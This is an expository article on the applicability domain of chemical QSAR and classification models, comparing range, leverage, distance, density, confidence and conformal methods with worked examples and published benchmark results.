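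The check can also support a prediction for a substance outside the boundary. Normally the assessor should disregard a prediction for a substance that is clearly outside, but the substance may be outside only because nobody had tested anything like it when the developers built the model. If later measurements show that the model predicts similar substances well, the OECD accepts that the prediction has become more reliable. It also suggests that a thorough assessment of one prediction may be more informative than the generic domain. The second edition of the OECD's *(Q)SAR Assessment Framework*, from 2024, adds a reporting format for results that combine several predictions.

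### Ideas that resemble the applicability domain

A detector's intended use is what its maker says it is for, such as screening carry-on bags for explosives. Every bag at the checkpoint is within the intended use, including one that contains a food that was not in the classifier's training data.

An instrument's calibration range runs from the smallest to the largest known amount that its users measured to set its scale. It closely resembles the training-data domain of a model with one descriptor, which runs from the lowest to the highest training value. But anyone relying on a calibration range has to assume they know which substance is present. If technicians calibrated a detector with 1 to 100 nanograms of RDX, a reading of 50 nanograms is within range even when the peak comes from a cosmetic with the same drift time.

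Makers of automated vehicles specify an operational design domain, the conditions under which a driving system is designed to function, such as motorways in daylight, at less than 100 kilometres per hour and without snow. Engineers define this domain in terms of the outside world, so an observer at the roadside can mostly check whether the conditions hold. An applicability domain depends on what the model learned, which the observer cannot see. An overturned lorry on a dry motorway at noon is within the operational design domain, but it may be outside the applicability domain of software that has learned only from upright lorries. A system might also be reliable at night although its maker has approved it only for daytime. The maker can extend the operational design domain to night driving by changing a document, but this does not improve how the software performs at night.

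In machine learning, out-of-distribution detection methods flag inputs that are unlikely to have come from the same population as the training data. These methods estimate something like the training-data domain, so they have the same weaknesses. They may reject a distant input that the model would have classified correctly, and they can miss an activity cliff because both molecules look typical of the training data.

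### Does a domain belong to the data, the model or the purpose?

One reason to define the domain by the training data is that a trained model has little else to base its predictions on. This definition is also convenient, because anyone with the training set can compute the domain once and use it for every model fitted to that set. The OECD's guidance describes a program called Ambit Disclosure that works this way. It requires the training set but no information about how the model works, which helps when a vendor keeps the algorithm secret.

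The OECD's guidance calls for each model to have its own domain, which depends on the descriptors and the statistical method as well as on the training chemicals. Suppose we fit two models to the same five alcohols and use both to predict the value for octanol. A straight line continues the trend and may come close to the true value, but a model that copies the value of the nearest training example returns the value for heptanol. The errors differ even though both models have the same training data and input. Descriptors also matter, because a model with a descriptor for "halogen next to the carbonyl group" could learn to separate ethyl acetate from ethyl chloroacetate, given suitable examples, but a model that uses only log P could not.

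The argument that the domain depends on what the model is used for rests on the words "given reliability", since somebody has to decide how much reliability is enough. According to the OECD, a wider domain increases coverage (the share of inputs that the domain accepts) but lets in chemicals that the model predicts less reliably, while a narrower one leaves more chemicals without a prediction. The OECD leaves the balance to the user and the regulatory context, and its 2023 framework suggests that the requirements may be lower for screening a database than for assessing a single substance.

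If purpose helps to set the domain, the same molecule can be inside a model's domain for one user and outside it for another. A developer who prints "in domain" next to each prediction may therefore not suit every user. Pistoia Alliance's *DS10*, a guidance page from a life-science industry group, suggests that developers report how the prediction error changes with distance from the training data, or with the model's confidence, so that each user can choose a cutoff.

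The reliability definition depends on the data, the model and the purpose. The data and the model together determine how often predictions are right in each region, and the purpose determines how often they need to be right. A boundary without a reliability figure shows only where the training data are.

### How often modellers state a domain

Many modellers do not define a domain. *A Review of Quantitative Structure–Activity Relationship (QSAR) Models to Predict Thyroid Hormone* (Evangelista and Papa, 2025) examined 86 models, published in 30 papers between 2010 and 2024, that predict whether chemicals interfere with the thyroid hormone system. The developers of 32 models (37%) had not explicitly defined a domain, although the OECD principles were six years older than the earliest of these papers. Evangelista and Papa call the finding alarming.

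The figure makes the neglect look somewhat worse than it was. Two of the papers, with two models each, covered only PCBs or their hydroxylated forms, and Evangelista and Papa consider it reasonable to assume that this narrow family of pollutants was the implied domain. A third paper, with nine models, did not define their domains in advance, but its authors later compared the training data with collections of pesticides, cosmetics and drugs. These three papers seem to account for 13 of the 32 models. More recent work looks better, since all four new modelling studies that the review describes from the first seven months of 2025 define a domain.

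Developers did define domains for the other 54 models, but they meant different things by the term. Many used leverage, which measures how far a chemical is from the centre of the training data, and others used similarity to individual training chemicals. Some used the probability that the classifier assigned to its own answer, which reflects the classifier's confidence rather than the chemical's resemblance to the training data.

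## Measuring distance from the training data

Leverage and similarity both depend only on an input's position relative to the training data. Klingspohn, Mathea and colleagues (2017), in *Efficiency of different measures for defining the applicability domain of classification models*, call this approach novelty detection and distinguish it from confidence estimation, which uses information from the trained classifier about its prediction.

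*Scikit-fingerprints* (2026), which describes a software library for chemists, lists 11 such measures. A 2005 review by Jaworska, Nikolova-Jeliazkova and Aldenberg sorted measures of this kind into four families, based on ranges, geometry, distance and probability density. Measures from different families often give conflicting results for the same input, and a model with one descriptor and ten training values can show why.

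### Ranges and hulls

The simplest measure accepts an input x if each of its descriptors lies between the lowest and highest training values:

min_j ≤ x_j ≤ max_j for every descriptor j

This measure requires no threshold. If the training values are the whole numbers from 1 to 10, it accepts 5.5 and rejects 11. Its main fault is that it checks each descriptor separately. Suppose the heavier molecules in a training set also have a higher log P. A heavy molecule with a low log P can then pass both range checks, although the training set contains nothing like it. Chemists can reduce this problem by applying principal component analysis first and taking the ranges of the resulting weighted sums.

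Ranges also become too strict when there are many descriptors. If a new input comes from the same population as n training inputs, the chance that its value for a given descriptor falls outside the training range is 2/(n + 1). For 100 training inputs, that is 2%. With ten unrelated descriptors, the chance that at least one is out of range is 18%, and with 100 it is 86%.

The convex hull is the smallest convex shape that contains the training data. An input lies inside it if it is a weighted average of training inputs:

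x = Σ w_i x_i, with every w_i ≥ 0 and Σ w_i = 1

The hull excludes the heavy molecule with the low log P, but it includes any gaps in the middle of the data. *A General Approach for Determining Applicability Domain of Machine Learning Models* (Schultz, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of training points arranged in a circle, whose hull includes all the empty space inside.

### Leverage

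Leverage measures how far an input is from the centre of the training data, allowing for the spread of the descriptors and the correlations between them:

h(x) = xᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹x

Here X is a table with one row for each training input, including a column of ones if the model has a constant term. With one descriptor and a constant term, the formula becomes 1/n plus the squared distance from the mean, divided by the sum of the squared distances of all the training values. For the values 1 to 10, that gives

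h(x) = 0.1 + (x − 5.5)²/82.5

The leverages of the training inputs always add up to the number of fitted coefficients, p + 1, where p is the number of descriptors. Their average is therefore (p + 1)/n, or 0.2 in this case. Chemists usually set the warning value at three times the average, which is 0.6. An input of 11 has a leverage of 0.47, so it counts as inside the applicability domain even though it lies outside the training range. An input of 12 has a leverage of 0.61, which puts it outside the domain.

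Accepting 11 is reasonable if the model is a straight line. The formula comes from linear regression, where leverage has an exact meaning. If the true relationship is a straight line and the training data scatter around it with variance σ², the variance of the fitted line's height at x is σ²h(x). This uncertainty grows gradually, with no jump at the last training value.

Now suppose that the ten training values form two clusters, with 1, 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 in one and 8, 8.5, 9, 9.5 and 10 in the other. The mean is still 5.5, and the formula becomes

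h(x) = 0.1 + (x − 5.5)²/127.5

Leverage is lowest (0.10) in the middle of the gap, where the nearest training value is 2.5 away. At the cluster centres, 2 and 9, it is about 0.20. The training values are also more spread out than before, so the measure now accepts 12 (leverage 0.43), although the data still end at 10.

Low leverage in the gap between two clusters makes sense for a straight line, because two well-separated clusters fix the line's position in the middle very well. But leverage is a poor guide for a classifier that copies the nearest training example, because within the range of the training data, such a classifier is least reliable in the middle of the gap.

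Chemists nevertheless use leverage with models that are far from linear. Hou, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Prediction of Transthyretin Binding for Thyroid Hormone Transport Disruption*, predicted how strongly chemicals bind to a protein that carries thyroid hormone in the blood. Their best model, a sequence of decision trees, used 25 descriptors and was fitted to 1,001 chemicals, so the warning value was 3 × 26/1,001, or about 0.08. The domain included 97.5% of the test chemicals and 96.0% of a further validation set, but the model explained only 58% and 55% of the variation in binding in those sets, compared with 89% in the training set. Hou and colleagues point out that all three sets came from the same chemical inventory, so the high coverage mainly shows that the chemicals resemble one another.

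### Extreme amounts and unknown ingredients

Chemometricians, who work with spectra of hundreds or thousands of points, usually check two numbers. They first use principal component analysis to summarise each spectrum by a few weighted sums, called scores. The first number, Hotelling's T-squared, measures how unusual the scores are:

T² = Σ t_a²/λ_a

Here t_a is the spectrum's score on component a, measured from the training average, and λ_a is the variance of that score in the training data. T² ranks inputs in the same order as the leverage h computed from the same scores, because h = 1/n + T²/(n − 1).

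The second number, the Q residual, measures what the scores leave out. The analyst rebuilds the spectrum from its scores and adds up the squared differences from the real one:

Q = Σ (x_j − x̂_j)²

Suppose an instrument records only three points. The training samples all contain one ingredient, which produces signals in the ratio 3 : 4 : 0, and its amount averages 10 units with a standard deviation of 2. The average spectrum is then (6, 8, 0), and a single score describes the amount. With 50 training samples, the usual 95% limit for T² is about 4.1. Assume instrument noise rarely pushes Q above 0.5.

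| Sample | Spectrum | T² | Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average amount | (6, 8, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Twice the average amount | (12, 16, 0) | 25 | 0 |
| Average amount plus an unknown ingredient | (6, 8, 3) | 0 | 9 |
| Average amount plus an unknown look-alike | (7.2, 9.6, 0) | 1 | 0 |

T² flags the sample with twice the average amount because its spectrum, though familiar in shape, is unusually strong. Q flags the first unknown ingredient because no amount of the known one could produce a signal at the third point. Neither number flags the look-alike, whose signals have the same ratio as the known ingredient's.

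Q is especially useful for a trained trace detector because the classifier may receive only the scores. In Felizzato and colleagues' laser-based detector, the classifier received only four scores, which left out 13% of the variation. If a new explosive produced a peak only in the part that the scores leave out, the peak would have no effect on the classifier's answer. A high Q would reveal the peak but not its cause, and lint from the cloth might raise Q just as much without changing the answer.

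### Nearest neighbours

Another approach is to measure the distance from an input to the training examples closest to it, usually as an average over the nearest k:

d_k(x) = (1/k) Σ d(x, x_(i)), for i = 1 to k

A common way to set the threshold is to compute the same average for each training input, using the other training inputs, and take the 95th percentile. In the two-cluster example with k = 1, every training value is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, so the threshold is 0.5. The measure rejects 5.5, which is 2.5 from the nearest training value, and 12, which is 2 away.

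With k = 1, a single stray training example, perhaps mislabelled, makes every input near it acceptable. A larger k prevents this, but it can exclude a small group of valid examples. If a training set contains only three spectra of one explosive and k is 5, a fourth spectrum of that explosive may look far from the training data because two of its five nearest neighbours belong to other substances.

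For molecules, chemists often replace distance with Tanimoto similarity. They describe each molecule by a fingerprint, a long list of structural features that it either has or lacks. If one molecule has a features, another has b, and they share c, then

similarity = c/(a + b − c)

If two molecules have 40 and 50 features and share 30 of them, their similarity is 30/60, or 0.5. Two identical fingerprints have a similarity of 1. The measure counts every feature equally, so it can't detect an activity cliff.

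### Kernel density

Density measures take account of how many training examples are nearby as well as how close they are. Kernel density estimation places a small hump, the kernel, on each training input and adds up the humps:

density(x) = (1/n) Σ K(x − x_i)

Schultz and colleagues first put all descriptors on the same scale. Their hump is an inverted parabola that falls to zero at a fixed distance, the bandwidth. They convert the density to a dissimilarity score by comparing it with the highest density at any training input:

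d(x) = 1 − density(x)/(highest density in the training set)

In the two-cluster example with a bandwidth of 1 and no rescaling, d is 0 at 2, 0.3 at the edge of the cluster, 0.7 at 3.5, and 1 from 4 to 7. The following table compares the measures on three inputs, with any d below 1 counted as inside.

| Input | Range | Leverage (limit 0.6) | Nearest neighbour (limit 0.5) | Density score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
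| 2 | Inside | 0.20, inside | 0, inside | 0, inside |
| 5.5 | Inside | 0.10, inside | 2.5, outside | 1, outside |
| 12 | Outside | 0.43, inside | 2, outside | 1, outside |

The score depends heavily on the bandwidth. If we increase the bandwidth from 1 to 4, the humps spread into the gap and the score at 5.5 falls from 1 to 0.47. The score is always 1 where no hump reaches, so an input just outside the training data gets the same score as one that is nothing like the training data.

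Density is also difficult to estimate with many descriptors, and Schultz and colleagues list this among the cases where their method may fail. If data are spread evenly over one descriptor, a window covering a tenth of its range captures a tenth of the data. With ten descriptors, the window has to cover 79% of each range to capture a tenth of the data, so it no longer measures local density.

To find out whether the score tracks real errors, Schultz and colleagues tested four types of model that predict a number, using four materials data sets and one artificial data set. They repeatedly left whole clusters of data out of training so that some test inputs would be far from the training data. They labelled a prediction "in domain" if its error was smaller than the average deviation of the true values from their mean. They then chose the cutoff on d that best reproduced these labels, as judged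 by the F1 score. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and combines precision (the share of accepted predictions that are in domain) with recall (the share of in-domain predictions that are accepted).

For individual predictions, F1 was between 0.65 and 0.95, and only 2 of the 20 combinations of data set and model fell below 0.7. However, F1 can be high even if the cutoff rejects nothing. In 7 of the 20 combinations, recall was 100% and precision was no higher than the share of all predictions that were in domain, so the chosen cutoff accepted practically everything. One of these had an F1 of 0.85. The distance score was still informative in those cases, since lower cutoffs gave higher precision.

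Schultz and colleagues also grouped predictions by their value of d and labelled each group good or bad by its typical error. The cutoff then separated good groups from bad ones perfectly in 16 of the 20 combinations. They caution that the grouping helped to produce these perfect results and that the cutoff may be overfitted because it was chosen to maximise F1. But errors generally increased with d, and *Accelerated Discovery of Materials with Extreme Work Functions through Uncertainty-Aware Multi-Fidelity Screening* (2026) found the same when it applied the method to a new materials problem.

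### Ten measures on the same chemicals

Sahigara, Mansouri and colleagues (2012), in *Comparison of Different Approaches to Define the Applicability Domain of QSAR Models*, compared ten measures on two models that predict how strongly chemicals build up in living things. Each model was a small neural network with five descriptors, trained on 378 chemicals. One test set contained 95 chemicals chosen at random from the same collection as the training set, and the other contained 108 from a different collection. The table shows seven of the measures, applied to the first model. The last column gives the typical error for rejected chemicals minus the typical error for accepted ones, in powers of ten, so a useful measure should have a large positive value.

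| Measure | Rejected, same collection (of 95) | Rejected, other collection (of 108) | Extra error of rejected chemicals, other collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges | 0 | 2 | 1.80 |
| Ranges after principal component analysis | 2 | 3 | 1.53 |
| Convex hull | 22 | 31 | 0.37 |
| Euclidean distance from the centre | 7 | 12 | 0.75 |
| Mahalanobis distance from the centre (equivalent to leverage) | 6 | 5 | 0.16 |
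| Five nearest neighbours, Euclidean | 8 | 13 | 1.34 |
| Kernel density | 29 | 46 | 0.37 |

The hull rejected 23% of the test chemicals from the same collection and the density measure rejected 31%, even though a random split should make these chemicals typical of the training data. The hull always contains every training chemical, but new chemicals from the same population can easily lie just outside it. The density measure may have a similar bias. If each training chemical's own hump counts towards its density, training chemicals appear to be in denser regions than new ones, and a threshold based on them will be too strict.

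The five-neighbour measure looks best in the table because it rejected a moderate number of chemicals, and the model's errors on them were much larger than on the rest. It did not have that advantage with the second model, which used different descriptors. It rejected 7 of that model's 108 chemicals, and their typical error was only 0.13 higher than that of the rest. Even for the first model, much of the improvement came from three chemicals whose build-up the model badly underestimated. The Mahalanobis distance, which is closely related to leverage, did worst. Among the 95 chemicals from the same collection, the first model was more accurate on those the Mahalanobis distance rejected than on those it accepted.

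Sahigara and colleagues concluded that no single measure is adequate for every case and recommended considering the results of all of them. Their results still suggest that some measures are more useful than others. Ranges rejected almost nothing, and the density measure improved both models' accuracy on the 108 chemicals, but only by rejecting over 40% of them.

### Coverage against error

Rejecting inputs lowers the error rate only if the model does worse on the rejected ones. If c is the coverage, the overall error rate is

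overall error = c · (error inside) + (1 − c) · (error outside)

In *Odor-Sight*, Sobral, Feitosa and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network on 3,781 molecules to predict whether a molecule has a smell, then tested it on another 420. Their domain measure accepted 380 of these (90.5% coverage). The network misclassified 35 of the accepted molecules (9.2%) and 6 of the 40 rejected ones (15.0%).

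The error rate for all 420 molecules was 9.8%, so the measure reduced it by only about half a percentage point. To avoid 6 errors, a user would have to discard 34 correct predictions, and 35 of the 41 errors would remain. The difference between 9.2% and 15.0% could also be due to chance. Rejecting 40 of the 420 molecules at random would catch 6 or more errors about 18% of the time.

The novelty score itself provides better evidence than the cutoff. When Sobral and colleagues ranked all 420 molecules by novelty, a misclassified molecule ranked above a correctly classified one 74% of the time. A score unrelated to errors would do so 50% of the time. A stricter cutoff might therefore catch more errors, but it would also reject more molecules.

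The trade-off was better for a model that predicts how well drug-like molecules block thrombin, an enzyme involved in blood clotting. According to *An Explainable Machine Learning-Based QSAR Framework for Predicting Thrombin Inhibitory Activity* (2026), a Tanimoto threshold accepted 962 of 1,038 test molecules. The model explained 60% of the variation in activity among the accepted molecules and none among the 76 rejected ones. But its predictions were not equally reliable for all the accepted molecules. Across quarters of the test set, ordered from least to most similar to the training data, the model explained 26%, 49%, 73% and 75% of the variation. The least similar quarter contained about 260 molecules, and only 76 were rejected in total, so most of that quarter must have been inside the domain.

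Rejecting inputs also causes problems at a checkpoint. If officers must investigate every swab that falls outside a trace detector's domain, a measure that rejects 10% of harmless swabs adds as much work as raising the false alarm rate by up to 10 percentage points. If they ignore such swabs, an attacker could get explosive through in an unusual mixture that falls outside the domain.

### Choosing the threshold

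The thresholds that chemists use are mostly conventions. Sahigara and colleagues tried several on the same 108 chemicals, always measuring Euclidean distance from the centre of the training data. A threshold of three times the average training distance rejected 1 chemical, while the average plus half a standard deviation rejected 36.

The warning value for leverage also varies. *Computer-Aided Strategy on 5-(Substituted benzylidene) Thiazolidine-2,4-Diones* (2024) multiplies the average leverage by 2.5 instead of 3. With training values from 1 to 10, this would lower the warning value from 0.6 to 0.5, so an input of 11.5, which has a leverage of 0.54, would fall outside the domain instead of inside it.

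Developers who combine several measures also have to decide what to do when the measures give different results. *GenoITS* (Vallés-Pardo, Serrano-Candelas and colleagues, 2024) checks predictions of DNA damage using ranges, leverage, Euclidean distance and Tanimoto similarity. It places a chemical inside the domain if it passes any one of the four checks, so the combined rule is at least as lenient as the most lenient check. *Graph Neural Networks vs. Traditional QSAR* (2025), which predicts smells, requires a molecule to pass both a Tanimoto similarity check and a distance check, which makes its rule at least as strict as the stricter of the two.

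A percentile threshold is less arbitrary, but it controls the share of inputs accepted, not how reliable the model's predictions are on them. A threshold at the 95th percentile of the training distances will reject roughly 5% of new inputs from the same population, regardless of how many the model gets wrong.

To connect the threshold to reliability, developers need inputs with known answers at a range of distances. Schultz and colleagues did this for a model of how atoms diffuse through materials, using chemical groups to decide which materials belonged in the domain. At the cutoff with the highest F1, 64% of the accepted materials belonged and recall was 80%. For 95% of the accepted materials to belong, they had to lower the cutoff on d from almost 1 to 0.45, which reduced recall to 20%.

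The test data also limit how high the threshold can be. *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026) discusses models that map environmental conditions from measurements at scattered sites. It describes a threshold based on how far the held-out sites were from the training data during testing, because the measured error applies only to distances that the test covered. If modellers hold out sites at random, most of those sites have close neighbours in the training data, so the threshold is lower and the accepted area much smaller than if they hold out whole regions.

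Developers should fix the measure and its threshold before they see the final test errors. *QSAR Development for Plasma Protein Binding* (Toma, Gadaleta and colleagues, 2018) compared seven measures on models that predict how much of a drug stays unbound in the blood. It judged each measure by the share of drugs it kept and by how much the results improved once the rejected drugs were removed. A different measure came out best for each of two models. One raised the explained variation from 65% to 68% while keeping 98% of the drugs, and the other raised it from 70% to 72% while keeping 87%. The true gains may be even smaller, because picking the best of seven measures tends to exaggerate the benefit.

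### Choosing the descriptors

Every distance depends on which descriptors it uses and how they are scaled. Suppose a new molecule has a weight of 300 and a log P of 2. One training molecule has a weight of 310 and the same log P, while another has the same weight and a log P of 6. Without scaling, the second is closer, at a distance of 4 against 10, even though its ratio of concentration in octanol to concentration in water is 10,000 times that of the new molecule. If we divide each descriptor by its standard deviation, say 100 for weight and 1.5 for log P, the distances become 0.1 for the first and 2.7 for the second.

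Adding descriptors can make a familiar input look new, and removing them can hide a real difference. Hou and colleagues began with 5,636 descriptors and kept 25, chosen for how informative they were about binding. They could not have computed leverage from the full set, because XᵀX has no inverse when there are more descriptors than training chemicals. But a chemical that is unusual only in the discarded descriptors will look ordinary by their domain measure. This does no harm if those descriptors are irrelevant to binding, but the training data can show that they are irrelevant only for the kinds of chemical the data contain.

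Sobral and colleagues took their descriptors from inside the neural network, where each layer describes every atom in a molecule by a list of numbers that reflects the atom's surroundings. Using the third layer's descriptions, they scored each atom by its average distance to its five nearest neighbours among 25,000 atoms from the training molecules. A molecule's novelty score was the highest score among its atoms. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the training molecules' scores, leaving out each molecule's own atoms when scoring it so that it could not count as its own neighbour.

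This measure accepted the cancer drug imatinib, even though the molecule's fingerprint as a whole was unlike anything in the training set. Each atom had familiar surroundings, but the combination was new. The measure also accepted three of the other five molecules that Sobral and colleagues had picked for being structurally remote from the training data. They see the acceptance of imatinib as an advantage because the measure uses the same representation as the network's predictions. However, a score based on the single most unusual atom may miss molecules that are novel because of how familiar parts fit together.

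The choice of layer mattered even more. When Sobral and colleagues computed the same kind of score from the network's final pooled layer, it ranked a misclassified molecule above a correctly classified one only 51% of the time, no better than chance.

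## Judging an input by the classifier's own confidence

Confidence estimation judges an input by the classifier's score. A distance measure doesn't use the score, so it gives the same value to two swabs equally far from the training data, even if one scores just above the alarm threshold and the other far above it. Klingspohn and colleagues expected confidence estimation to predict errors better than distance, because most errors occur near the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer switches from one class to the other. The classes tend to overlap there, either because some training labels are wrong or because the descriptors are too coarse to separate them.

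### Three ways to measure confidence

Many classifiers compute a probability for each class. Linear discriminant analysis fits a bell curve to each class and compares the curves' heights at the new input. A nearest-neighbour classifier uses the classes of the closest training examples, so if four of the five closest are explosives, the probability of an explosive is 80%. A random forest consists of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the input into a small group of training examples and calculates what share of the group belongs to each class. The forest then averages these shares.

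Other classifiers, such as support vector machines, compute a signed distance s from the boundary. Platt scaling converts this into a probability,

p = 1/(1 + e^−(w₀ + w₁s))

with w₀ and w₁ fitted to examples whose class is known. The conversion does not change which inputs rank as most certain.

A third approach is to train several models and see whether they agree. The simplest measure is the share of models that give the majority answer. Sushko's doctoral thesis, *Applicability domain of QSAR models* (2011), describes a measure that combines disagreement with distance from the boundary. Suppose the two classes are labelled −1 and 1, so that the threshold is 0, and the models' average output for a chemical is 0.5. The measure is the area on the wrong side of 0 under a normal curve centred on 0.5, with the same standard deviation as the models' outputs. This area is 2% if the standard deviation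 is 0.25 and 16% if it is 0.5. With an average output of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.25, it is 34%.

### Near the boundary and far from the data

Confidence and distance can disagree in both directions, even with a single descriptor. Suppose harmless training samples average 4 and threats average 8, both with a standard deviation of 2, and the classes are equally common. Linear discriminant analysis then gives

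P(threat) = 1/(1 + e^−(x − 6))

| Input x | Standard deviations from the nearer class average | Probability of a threat |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 1 | 98% |
| 30 | 11 | 99.999999996% |

An input of 6 is in the middle of the training data, so it would pass any test based on distance, but the classifier can do no better than chance on it. The input of 30 is unlike anything in the training data, yet the classifier's odds of a threat are 26 billion to one.

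The odds are so high because the formula compares the two classes only with each other. A value of 30 is extremely improbable for a threat, but even more improbable for a harmless sample, and the probabilities of the two classes must add up to 100%. The formula has no category for a reading caused by a faulty amplifier.

Other classifiers' confidence can also mislead far from the training data, for different reasons. A nearest-neighbour classifier reports 100% confidence if the five nearest training examples share a class, however far away they are. A decision tree treats everything beyond its last split alike, so it gives a remote input the same probability as the training examples at the edge. An ensemble can expose the problem if its members disagree about a remote input, but a hundred trees fitted to much the same data may all agree.

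### Thirty models of one test

The Ames test exposes bacteria to a chemical to see whether it causes mutations, a sign that it may also cause cancer. For a challenge in 2009, twelve research teams built 29 models to predict the test's result from a chemical's structure. In *Applicability Domains for Classification Problems*, Sushko, Novotarskyi and colleagues (2010) used these models and their average, the consensus model, to compare measures of reliability. The data covered 6,542 chemicals, 54% of which caused mutations. A random third of the chemicals, 2,181 in all, formed the test set.

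For each measure, the team sorted the test chemicals from most to least reliable and found the largest share, counting from the top, on which a model was still 90% accurate. They chose 90% because laboratories that repeat the Ames test on the same chemical agree about that often. For each of the 20 models that produced a continuous score, the team ranked 14 measures from best (1) to worst (14). The table shows the average ranks of eight of these measures.

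| Measure | Uses | Average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement and distance from the boundary, from the models' yes-or-no answers | Confidence | 1.8 |
| Share of models that agree | Confidence | 2.2 |
| Disagreement and distance from the boundary, from the models' scores | Confidence | 3.0 |
| How far one model's score is from the nearest class label | Confidence | 6.7 |
| Leverage, relative to the highest in the training data | Distance | 9.0 |
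| Average distance to three neighbours (first set of descriptors) | Distance | 10.2 |
| Average distance to three neighbours (second set of descriptors) | Distance | 12.3 |
| Leverage | Distance | 12.5 |

The combined measure based on the models' scores identified 41% to 69% of the chemicals, depending on the model, as ones the model could predict with 90% accuracy. (The journal article's summary gives 30–60%.) The best distance measure identified at most 16%, and plain leverage identified none for any model.

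Methods for rejecting chemicals are easier to compare when they reject the same number. One team had supplied a one-class support vector machine that judged 135 of the test chemicals to be outside the domain. Their linear model classified 73% of these correctly, and 81% of the rest. When Sushko rejected the 135 chemicals on which the ensemble was least certain, the same model had classified only 53% of them correctly, so this method removed many more errors.

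The ensemble measures had an advantage because they used the consensus model, the most accurate of the 30. Among the remaining measures, those based on confidence were still the best. But confidence can fail when a model's scores contain too little information. One support vector machine gave almost every chemical a score near −1 or 1, and the distance from the score to the nearest label did not identify any group of chemicals that the model classified with 90% accuracy. For a random forest whose scores were more spread out, the same measure identified such a group containing 62% of the chemicals.

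Confidence also partly reflected the quality of the laboratory data. Among chemicals with at least three Ames results, repeated tests agreed 97% of the time for the 150 with the most reliable predictions and 91% for the 150 with the least reliable. A distance measure does not capture this uncertainty, because a chemical can have many close neighbours whose labels are all doubtful.

### Ten data sets and six classifiers

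Klingspohn and colleagues checked whether the result held more widely, using ten data sets of a few hundred to several thousand entries each and six types of classifier, including random forests, neural networks and linear discriminant analysis. They compared confidence measures with seven distance measures, all based on an input's five nearest training examples. They split each data set into five parts and used each part in turn as the test set.

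Their yardstick was the area under an ROC curve. They arranged the test inputs in one line, with the most reliable predictions of one class at the top, the most reliable predictions of the other at the bottom and the doubtful ones in between. A good measure puts the errors in the middle, where they do least damage to the curve. If a measure places the errors at random, the area is

(sensitivity + specificity)/2

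where sensitivity and specificity are the shares of the two classes that the classifier gets right. The largest possible area is

1 − (1 − sensitivity)(1 − specificity)

On a set of Ames test results, a random forest had a sensitivity of 0.823 and a specificity of 0.770, so random placement would give an area under the ROC curve of 0.797 and perfect placement would give 0.959. The forest's own class probability reached 0.87, about 45% of the possible improvement over random placement. The best distance measure, based on the angle between descriptor vectors, reached 0.81, or about 8%.

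For all six classifiers, every confidence measure had a better average rank than every distance measure. On average, the classifier's built-in class probability, or its equivalent from a regression version of the same method, was always the best measure or tied for best within rounding. The gap between the best and worst measures was only 0.02 to 0.14 in area, but as the Ames example shows, the whole available range can be small. The forest's class probability beat random placement on all ten data sets, while the angle measure did so on five and the three measures based on Tanimoto similarity did so on at most one.

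For the Ames data, the forest's error rate varied much more with confidence than with distance. It stayed below 10% at each confidence level within the most confident 30% of predictions, but rose above 30% among the least confident fifth. When the team sorted the same predictions by distance, the error rate hardly changed from one end to the other.

Klingspohn and colleagues explain this by noting that an isolated input can be on either side of the boundary. It may be on the wrong side because there were too few training data nearby to fix the boundary's position. It may also be isolated because it is an extreme example of its class, far from the boundary. A distance measure rejects the input in both cases, even though the classifier will probably get it right in the second.

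Confidence did not help when the classifier was poor. On data about liver damage, no combination achieved an area under the curve above 0.59, and the class probabilities were about as unreliable as the predictions.

### Neither benchmark contained a real shift

In both studies the test inputs came from the same collections as the training inputs, mostly by random division. Sushko's results confirm that the two sets were alike. With thresholds chosen for 90% accuracy on the training chemicals, accuracy on the test chemicals differed significantly from 90% in only 2 of 240 combinations of model and measure.

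A distance measure can prevent errors only if some inputs are far from the training data. Suppose a classifier errs on 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of remote ones. On a test set of 1,000 inputs, 10 of them remote, it will make about 104 errors, and a perfect distance measure can catch the 5 that fall on remote inputs. If 300 of the 1,000 inputs are remote, it will make about 220 errors, and the same measure can catch 150. The benchmarks show that confidence works better than distance when few inputs are remote, but they provide little evidence about what happens when many are.

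Sushko applied one model, an ensemble of neural networks, to three outside collections of chemicals. The ensemble's confidence implied 90% accuracy for 38% of 2,355 chemicals that industry produces in large volumes, 23% of 68,778 chemicals from a European inventory, and 6% of 228,899 compounds offered for drug screening. The share for the original data was about 25%. Confidence therefore fell on the most unfamiliar collection, as a user would want. But nobody ran Ames tests on the 12,849 drug-screening compounds in that 6%, so the 90% accuracy estimate for them comes from the original chemicals.

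### Conformal prediction

A class probability of 90% does not guarantee that the classifier is right 90% of the time. Conformal prediction adds a guarantee by comparing each new input with a calibration set, a group of inputs with known classes that the developers did not use to train the classifier.

1. Choose a score for how strange an input looks with a given label, such as 1 minus the classifier's probability for that label.
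2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration inputs with its true label.
3. Give the new input each possible label in turn and compute its score.
4. For each label, calculate p = (number of calibration scores at least as high + 1)/(n + 1).
5. Keep every label whose p-value is above a chosen error rate ε.

Suppose a detector has 19 calibration swabs. Twelve score between 0.01 and 0.10, and the other seven score 0.12, 0.18, 0.25, 0.33, 0.48, 0.60 and 0.75. The error rate is 10%.

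| Classifier's probability of explosive | p-value for "explosive" | p-value for "harmless" | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | (7 + 1)/20 = 0.40 | (0 + 1)/20 = 0.05 | Explosive |
| 55% | (3 + 1)/20 = 0.20 | (2 + 1)/20 = 0.15 | Both |
| 99.999999996% | (19 + 1)/20 = 1.00 | (0 + 1)/20 = 0.05 | Explosive |

Labelling the first swab "harmless" would make it stranger than anything in the calibration set, so the procedure drops that label. Neither label would make the second swab strange enough to rule that label out, so the swab could be either.

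The labels kept are guaranteed to include the true one at least 90% of the time if the new swab comes from the same population as the 19 calibration swabs. In that case, its score with its true label is equally likely to have any rank among the 20 scores. The chance that it is one of the two highest, which would give a p-value of 0.10 or less, is therefore 2 in 20. Ties can only make the procedure more cautious. The guarantee holds even for a bad classifier, which will just leave more swabs with both labels.

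The argument assumes that the 20 swabs are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, so nothing distinguishes the new swab from the others. Independent draws from one population meet this assumption. If the calibration swabs came from a laboratory and the new one comes from the field, the assumption fails and the guarantee no longer holds, without any visible sign.

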